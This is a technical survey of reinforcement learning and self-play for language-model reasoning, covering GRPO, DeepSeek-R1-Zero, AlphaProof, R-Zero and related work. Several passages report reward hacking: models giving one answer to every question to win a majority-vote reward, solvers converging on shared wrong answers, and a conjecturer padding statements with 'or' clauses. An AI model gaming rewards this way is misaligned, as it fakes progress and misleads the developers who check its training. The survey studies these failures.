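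Researchers have found evidence that models' output lacks variety. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different language models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Kang and colleagues report that their generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text.

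However, Kirk's result shows that post-training can make a model's answers less varied even if its pre-training data contain no generated text. Models from different companies may also resemble one another because they were trained on similar data. The web's changing style is also weak evidence of collapse. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as common as in 2023, and that the use of words typical of AI text, such as "delve", had more than doubled. This could be because AI now writes more of the web, even if no model's output is less varied than its predecessor's.

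A direct test would be to train the same model on a recent crawl with and without the generated pages, then compare accuracy on rare facts and variety of output over several generations of models. Removing the generated pages would be hard, since the detector Open Pangram misses over a quarter of fully generated English text in benchmark tests. Using only pages from before 2023 would avoid most generated text but also exclude everything people have written since, so the comparison could not separate the effect of generated text from the effect of older data.

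## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (2024–2026)

The generated text that helped in pre-training mostly carried facts from web pages or another model. In mathematics and programming, a model can improve with much less outside information, just whether each of its answers is right or wrong. Reinforcement learning on this feedback has produced much larger gains than the earlier loops of filtering a model's answers and fine-tuning on those that remained. Researchers still disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

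### Scoring each answer against its group

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard method, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question *q*, the current model writes a group of *G* answers, and each answer *o_i* gets a reward *r_i*. The program then calculates how far each reward is from the group's average, a quantity called the advantage:

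$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, 4 of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

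In full, training looks for parameters θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

The ratio ρ_i is the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Once a good answer is 1 + ε times as likely as before, making it more likely brings no gain, and a similar limit applies to bad answers. This clipping stops one noisy batch from changing the model too much. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio to each token, but in the simplest version all tokens in an answer have the same advantage. A sound step in a wrong answer therefore becomes less probable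 along with the mistake.

PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. The second network is usually about as large as the model, so GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group's average reward instead.

*DeepSeekMath* also compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers only, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning worked better when the answers came from the latest version of the model instead of the initial one, especially late in training. GRPO did better still, which the paper attributes to GRPO using graded rewards and penalising wrong answers as well as reinforcing right ones.

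### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek changed expectations in January 2025 when it released DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a later *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, a large pre-trained model. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written reasoning because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

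The prompt template included instructions for the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The model earned a rule-based reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, regardless of the reasoning's content. A program checked the answer by comparing it with the known result or by running code.

Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average of human competitors. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

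The answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when reconsidering its work. After 8,200 steps, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Part of the gain therefore came from using more computation per answer.

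AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the model may have seen some of them in pre-training. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since the starting model had the same pre-training, but reinforcement learning could have made the model better at recalling answers.

R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To produce the more usable DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The table compares R1-Zero with the first intermediate model and the final one.

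| Test | R1-Zero | First intermediate model | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

The human-style examples made the model better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, and R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. R1-Zero's training had done little for ordinary requests. These have no answer key, so for R1 the company used reward models trained on preferences. It limited these rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding, in their survey of recursive self-improvement, that gains are strongest with formal verifiers and weakest when models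 assess themselves.

A correct final answer is also weak evidence about the reasoning before it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short, and whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding only the outcome does not ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or that another model can derive the answer from it.

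### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the closest descendant of AlphaZero among these systems. Google DeepMind announced it in July 2024, and Thomas Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, so Lean serves the same purpose as the rules of the game did for AlphaZero.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a training loop in which a language model proposes proof steps and a search combines them until Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof. The model then trains on each verified proof so that it can attempt harder problems.

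In self-play, a program always faces an opponent about as strong as itself. Proving theorems involves no opponent, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems, including some easy enough for a beginner. Few formal problems existed, so the company fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million informal ones into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025), presumably because the model translated many problems in several ways. Mistranslations do less harm than one might expect, because a proof or disproof of the resulting statement is still correct even though the problem has changed.

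AlphaProof also trained during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated variants of each problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the successful proofs until it found a full solution to the original. Easier variants can give the system proofs to train on before it can prove the original problem.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. These included the hardest problem in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. It failed to solve either combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's 21 points alone would have earned bronze.

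People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes outside experts, including the computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras, who pointed out that Olympiad problems use a known and fairly fixed set of concepts, whereas research often has to introduce new ones. Another, Carles Sierra, noted that formal proofs are only as reliable as their axioms.

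### Does the training add new ability?

*DeepSeekMath* had already reported that reinforcement learning made the majority answer across samples more accurate but did not improve pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The paper suggested that training had made correct answers more likely without improving the model's fundamental capabilities.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images to compare Qwen and Llama models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter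 starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 in one attempt | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Chance of solving problem 2 in one attempt | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.16 | 0.475 |
| Average pass@256 | 0.997 | 0.5 |

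With one attempt, the trained model's success rate is about three times the starting model's, but the starting model overtakes it at seven attempts. By 256 attempts, the starting model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

Ideal reweighting with an exact verifier could not cause this loss, because it would raise both probabilities to 1. But GRPO trains on only small groups of answers. With 16 attempts at problem 2, the starting model has a 72% chance of producing no correct answer, in which case that problem contributes nothing to training. Meanwhile, training on problem 1 changes parameters that the model also uses for problem 2. A real network would rarely reach a probability of exactly zero, but 0.0001 would have nearly the same effect, with a 2.5% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.

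Lucky guesses could also favour the starting model, whose answers vary more. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. Among school mathematics problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts, the starting model gave sound reasoning at least once on 24 of 25, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

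Yue and colleagues also found that the starting models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers let models solve additional problems. They concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time were limited by the starting model, but expected that longer training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might do better.

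### Longer training and easier steps

In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and periodically reset the reference model. The trained model beat the starting model over a wide range of *k* and solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak.

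Many of the mathematics models Yue and colleagues tested were trained only on two standard problem sets, so the two results need not conflict. Short training on familiar kinds of problem may mostly concentrate probability, while long training on unfamiliar kinds may build skills the starting model hardly had.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues that the problems a model needs to learn from, those at the edge of its ability, yield no correct answers to reinforce. The paper argues that the model needs some outside structure before rewards become informative, and that a curriculum can provide it. This is plausible, since GPT-J had learned addition in much the same way, starting with short sums and moving to longer ones. AlphaProof applied the same idea to individual contest problems by training on variants of each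 one.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to 5% per attempt. Given 256 attempts, the model would have solved it 0.03% of the time before training and would almost always solve it afterwards, so anyone using the model would call that a new ability. One can also say that training only amplified what was there, because the starting model could in principle have found the answer.

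### A few decisions in each answer

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described the dispute as still open in October 2026. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested the model before and after training on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also changed the starting model's answers as it wrote them, to see which changes reproduced the gains from training.

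In the most informative experiment, the starting model wrote the answer, but wherever its most probable token differed from the trained model's, the program used the trained model's token. The two differed at about 4% of tokens.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Starting model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Starting model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.44% | 43.33% |
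| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

These few tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). They influenced everything written after them. The mixed answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's.

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to do the same recovered about a third of the gain. This counts against the view that training mainly teaches mathematics, because the word has no mathematical content. Most of the gain still came from later choices, and simple substitutes did not reproduce it. The trained model used "Wait" about 19 times as often as the starting model, but inserting the word by fixed rules did not work. Using the starting model's own most probable token wherever the two models disagreed raised pass@1 only to 14.74%.

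The results also count against a simple version of the sharpening theory, in which a model improves by concentrating on answers it already considers probable. Zhang and colleagues approximately sampled from the starting model's distribution raised to the fourth power. On MATH-500, an easier test, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. The sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME. But the method had trouble with long answers, and 22% of its AIME answers ended without a result, so exact sharpening might do better.

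At 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Training had therefore taught the model useful choices, but had also removed variety that it could have kept while making them. The mixture runs both models for every token, so it is useful for diagnosis but does not save compute. The main experiments used one small model trained on mathematics, and the results may not hold for long training runs on many kinds of task.

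### Entropy collapse and the ceiling on gains

The trained model's answers were less varied. Sixteen of its answers to the same problem had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the starting model. This is a symptom of entropy collapse, in which a policy becomes nearly deterministic.

Entropy falls when tokens that are already probable earn above-average rewards, and rises when improbable tokens do. Probable tokens appear in most of the answers a model samples, including most of the correct ones, so training usually reinforces them. In 2025 Ganqu Cui and colleagues found that, without measures to preserve entropy, accuracy *R* followed entropy *H* closely:

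$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. The model in effect gains accuracy by losing variety, and its accuracy can't rise above *b* − *a*, the value it reaches when entropy is zero. This pattern appears in particular training runs but is not a law, since other researchers have kept models improving without a loss of entropy.

The clipping in GRPO can make the problem worse. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but clipping never restrains the increase of a token at 0.9, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to give unlikely tokens more room. For the first stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which would let the token at 0.01 reach 0.11 in one round. Guo and colleagues warn that a low limit blocks learning from many tokens, while a high one can make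 training unstable.

Even training that stays stable has diminishing returns. In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues reported experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Accuracy on questions kept out of training followed an S-shaped curve as the amount of computation *C* grew:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

*R*₀ is the starting accuracy, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the computation needed to get halfway from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose accuracy starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, *B* is 1 and *C*_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours. Accuracy is then 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56.4% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase adds only about three percentage points.

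Many details of the algorithm changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling but hardly changed the ceiling. Other changes, such as using a larger model or allowing longer answers, raised it. The curve was regular enough to predict the results of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, but it describes one model training on one collection of problems. Training on new problems might still raise the ceiling, and the curve does not directly measure performance on tasks outside the collection.

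### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek published the weights of R1-Zero, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests. Other groups have reproduced the basic effect on smaller models, including Zhang and colleagues, who nearly doubled AIME accuracy. However, the only account of the original training run comes from DeepSeek. Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored its solutions under the olympiad's rules, but the description of its training comes from Google DeepMind itself.

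Unsolved mathematical problems are a harder test, because no answer key exists and the model cannot have memorised the solution. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. The system improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. Many of its solutions are explicit constructions, such as arrangements of points, so other mathematicians can calculate how good they are. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of the solutions with a few months' work.

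AlphaEvolve searches without training the underlying language model. The model writes and revises programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones go into later prompts. Such a search can produce a discovery from one success among thousands of failures. A training method that raises pass@1 but makes rare solutions less likely could therefore make a model worse at this kind of search.

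## Language models that set problems for themselves (2025–2026)

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof learned from whether their answers were correct, but both relied on large collections of problems that people had written. A model learns less from a fixed collection once it can solve most of the problems every time. In 2025 several groups had language models write the problems as well as answer them, and reported large gains without any human-written problems. When researchers continued this kind of training for longer, the gains levelled off or reversed.

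### The proposer and the solver

In each round, the proposer writes problems and the solver makes several attempts at each. A reference answer comes from a source such as a program or a vote among the solver's own answers. The solver is rewarded for matching it, the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, and reinforcement learning updates both. The two roles may be one model with two different prompts, or two copies trained separately. Papers also call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer or questioner. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) expresses several of these methods as a single objective with different choices of the two rewards.

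The closest analogue to self-play in Go would reward the proposer whenever the solver fails. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes this as a minimax game in which one model plays both roles, with the solver maximising a reward and the proposer minimising it. But written questions have no equivalent of the rules of Go, which ensure that every position is legal. A proposer could win every time by asking unanswerable questions, from which the solver would learn nothing.

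Most methods therefore reward the proposer for problems that the solver sometimes gets right. If the solver succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01 or 0.99. Without variance, a method such as GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. The variance also gives a lower bound on how far the solver is from an ideal policy. This supports a preference for problems of medium difficulty but does not prove that the solver learns the most from them, because the true distance may be well above the bound.

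### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a Python interpreter as the verifier. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The proposer can set problems that it can't solve, because running a program is much easier than predicting its output.

The solver then gets part of this information and has to supply the rest. Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. In a deduction task, the solver predicts the output from the program and the input. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that works, so [6] would also be correct. In an induction task, it gets a description and some input-output pairs and has to write a program that also works on further pairs.

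The interpreter also screens the problems. A program has to run without errors, avoid certain packages that could do damage, and give the same output when run twice. The proposer's prompt includes a few earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, but zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

This reward favours problems that are harder than middling. If the success rate comes from *n* attempts, a problem that the solver gets right with probability *p* earns on average

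$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, the average reward is highest, at 0.65, for a problem with about a 26% chance of success. For a problem with a 1% chance, the average is only 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in code improved its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all its training problems were about code. The average gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points.

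Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat earlier ones trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems, but it started from the code version of Qwen2.5. Starting from the general version, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, while another group's model trained from the same starting point on 57,000 human-selected problems reached 48.6%. So the self-written problems were a good substitute for human-selected ones, but not clearly better.

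Most of the benefit came from training the solver. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer for problems without training it, the general model still reached 45.4%. Hiding the earlier problems from the proposer lowered the score more, to 43.8%, perhaps because its problems became less varied.

### SPIRAL

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) returned to games in *SPIRAL*, where one language model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. Each move sets the opponent a new problem, and the rules determine who wins, so the model needs no separate proposer or answer key.

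One model plays both sides, so it has to learn from rewards that always add up to zero, and the two sides may have unequal chances of winning. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average reward is then 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtract it from the reward. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, who started at a disadvantage. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

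After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which involved the games, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The model reached 43.4% when trained on Kuhn poker alone, and 39.7% when trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a much larger Qwen model. Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits useful in both the games and the tests, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

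That explanation is plausible, but such simple games cannot have taught the model much mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, gained only 2.0 points. This suggests that much of the other model's larger gain came from learning to use its existing knowledge more systematically, though the two models also differ in other ways.

### R-Zero

Most answers can't be checked by running a program or applying the rules of a game. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the outside verifier with a majority vote. It uses two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger trains briefly and then writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The solver then trains with GRPO on the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers agree.

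If a share *a* of the answers agree with the majority, the challenger's reward is

$$1 - 2\left|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests, and the label accuracies are estimates with Google's Gemini as the judge.

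| Round | Mathematics score | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | – |
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% |

In *R-Zero*, the model gained 6.5 points over three rounds, 5.5 of them in the first. Training on questions from an untrained challenger gave a score of 44.4%, according to the project's web page. The trained challenger was therefore more useful than the trained proposer in *Absolute Zero*.

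Huang and colleagues also report a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning, but that average includes the mathematics score. The average gain on the three general tests alone was 4.8 points.

The questions did become harder. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's. The vote also became less reliable, which probably contributed to the decline, but Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety or growing bias, as in model collapse, contributed too. Their reason is that a model with 0.6 billion parameters started to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with fewer than half correct.

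Keeping the two roles in separate models helped. When a single model played both, its score peaked after one round, and by the third round only 33% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### What "zero data" leaves out

In these papers, "zero data" means that people supply no problems or answers after pre-training. AlphaZero started from random parameters, but a language model with random parameters could not write a program that runs. All these language models had already trained on huge amounts of human text, including mathematics and code. People also wrote the prompts, including R-Zero's instruction that the challenger act as an expert setter of competition problems.

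Much of the improvement may also come from bringing out what the base model learned in pre-training, since very different training methods lead to nearly the same score. On the tests used for Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the developer had post-trained in the usual way, scored 46.7%, and the same base model trained by self-play scored 46.8%. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.6% after training on human-labelled mathematics problems and 49.9% after training with R-Zero.

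In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards could improve the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, though they did little for models from other families. A control run with random rewards would therefore make gains on Qwen models easier to interpret. The main results measure single attempts at each problem, so they don't show whether self-play enabled the model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on those it could already sometimes solve.

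Researchers also needed outside information to decide when to stop the loops. R-Zero's own signals did not show that the fourth round would make the model worse. Huang and colleagues discovered the decline by testing the model on human-written problems with known answers.

### When agreement replaces the answer key

Rewarding a model by a vote among its own answers can push it away from the truth in a single training step. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded vote, in which an answer's reward is the fraction of the solver's answers that match it. Suppose a solver writes 16 answers to a question. Nine contain the same error, five are correct, and two are wrong, each in a different way. Each of the nine gets a reward of 9/16, while each correct answer gets 5/16.

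| Answers | Reward for each | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with the same error | 9/16 = 0.56 | +0.80 |
| 5 correct | 5/16 = 0.31 | −0.62 |
| 2 with other errors | 1/16 = 0.06 | −2.04 |

The average reward is (9 × 9 + 5 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 256 = 0.42. The correct answers earn less than this, so training makes them less probable and the shared wrong answer more probable. If the eleven wrong answers had all been different, the same five correct answers would have won the vote. The effect of training therefore depends on whether the errors agree, as well as on how many there are.

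R-Zero's simpler rule gives a reward of 1 to the majority answer and 0 to all others, which would discourage the correct answers even more. Its challenger would also earn 0.875 out of 1 for this question, because agreement is close to one half. The challenger can therefore earn the same reward for a difficult but useful question as for one on which the solver is about to learn a mistake.

A faulty question can also pass R-Zero's filter, which checks only whether answers agree. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) studies this weakness by measuring how many questions are valid and training solvers on matched sets of original and repaired questions.

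In 2025 Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues trained models on existing mathematics problems, with no proposer, and rewarded answers that matched the majority vote among the model's own answers. At first, the models improved about as much as models trained with the correct answers. With longer training, performance could collapse suddenly, because the models had learned to earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. This kind of failure can therefore happen without bad questions from a proposer.

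### The data gate

Pu and colleagues tested whether a training loop's method of rewarding answers or its selection of problems matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs it had written. Their data gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and produced the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in the right format could enter the training data.

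They also varied the source of the reference answer. The solver's reward came either from the interpreter or from agreement among the solver's own answers. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer claimed. They tried seven combinations, first with Python and then with a language of 15 operations on whole numbers.

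| Gate | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
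| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language. In Python, accuracy improved greatly in every run with the gate and fell almost to zero in every run without it.

The runs without a gate failed for two reasons. Solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers, and within about 200 steps their reward was near its maximum while their accuracy was near zero. Solvers rewarded by the interpreter failed because the training pool filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous, for instance because it depended on the order in which Python happened to store items. For those programs, even comparing answers with the interpreter's actual output was uninformative.

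The tiny language is an exception that supports this explanation. Every valid expression in it evaluates to exactly one whole number, so problems cannot be ambiguous. In this language, solvers rewarded by the interpreter stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate, but those rewarded for agreement still got worse.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. Only three gated combinations, all with one small model, support the first claim. The gate also brings in outside information, because the interpreter determines which problems are well defined, but it doesn't give the solver any answers. Accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67 through agreement alone, which suggests that the model already had much of the skill and needed to apply it more reliably.

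They then let a fraction of the failed programs through the gate, using the combination that relied on the model's own claims and agreement. Admitting 5% of them lowered accuracy on the trained task only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 with 20% admitted, but fell to 0.004 with 40%. At 40%, the average over several kinds of test stayed near its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

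In another run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate throughout. Oddly, the same leak had done almost no harm when it was there from the start. Results may therefore vary a good deal from run to run, and the exact thresholds are uncertain.

A strict gate prevented collapse, but learning still stopped. In the run where the interpreter supplied both references, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver practised on stored problems, and levelled off after about 440. Late in training with a strict gate, the proposer had nearly run out of useful problems, since fewer than 1% of the problems it produced were both valid and of suitable difficulty.

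### Self-guided self-play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, try to keep the proposer useful for longer. They note that "in principle, nothing bounds" the learning of self-play methods, but that existing ones for language models reach a plateau. They attribute the plateau to reward hacking. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty learns to write needlessly complicated problems, which are hard enough to earn high rewards but teach the solver little.

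They tested this on 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used, with the aim of proving as many as possible. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained for Lean, served as solver, conjecturer and guide. In each round:

1. For every target statement that the solver has not yet proved, the conjecturer writes a related but simpler one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
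3. The guide scores each new statement for how relevant it is to its target and how clearly it is written.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of statements that it proves at most half the time. The conjecturer trains on the product of a difficulty reward and the guide's score.

The difficulty reward is zero for statements that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% of the batch. For the rest, it is 1 minus the solver's success rate. This reward is multiplied by the guide's score, so a statement of ideal difficulty still gets a total reward of zero if the guide scores it zero.

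Bailey and colleagues ran this for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier experiments. They counted a target as solved once any attempt succeeded, and fitted the same S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% of the targets. They report that this is 7% higher than the ceiling for their best reinforcement learning method without self-play. The full method passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

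The 7-billion-parameter model also eventually solved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the larger model had four attempts at each target, while the smaller one had about 1,600 during training. The comparison shows that long self-play can make up for a model's smaller size on a fixed set of problems, but not that the smaller model became the better prover in general.

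The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative because both methods started from the same model. Self-play eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning never solved. But self-play had about twice as many attempts, so the conjecturer may not account for all of the difference.

Without the unsolved targets in its prompt or the guide's score, the conjecturer wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. An untrained conjecturer helped only until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem that conjecturer wrote.

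When the conjecturer had targets but no guide, it produced more usable problems than it did under the full method, but the solver learned less from them. Over time, the conclusions of the new statements grew to nearly ten times the normal length, and over 80% of the statements took the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets. Proving one part proves the whole statement, so the conjecturer can adjust the difficulty by adding clauses, without any new mathematics.

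The fitted ceiling without the guide was 65.5%, 1.6 points below the full method's. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. The evidence that the guide raises the ceiling is therefore weak. The guide more clearly helped during the run, since the full method was ahead at every point.

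The solver's attempts also have to remain varied. With CISPO, a method that scores answers in groups as GRPO does, entropy collapse left the solver either always proving a given statement or never proving it. Nearly every new statement then earned the conjecturer no reward, and the final result was no better than with CISPO alone.

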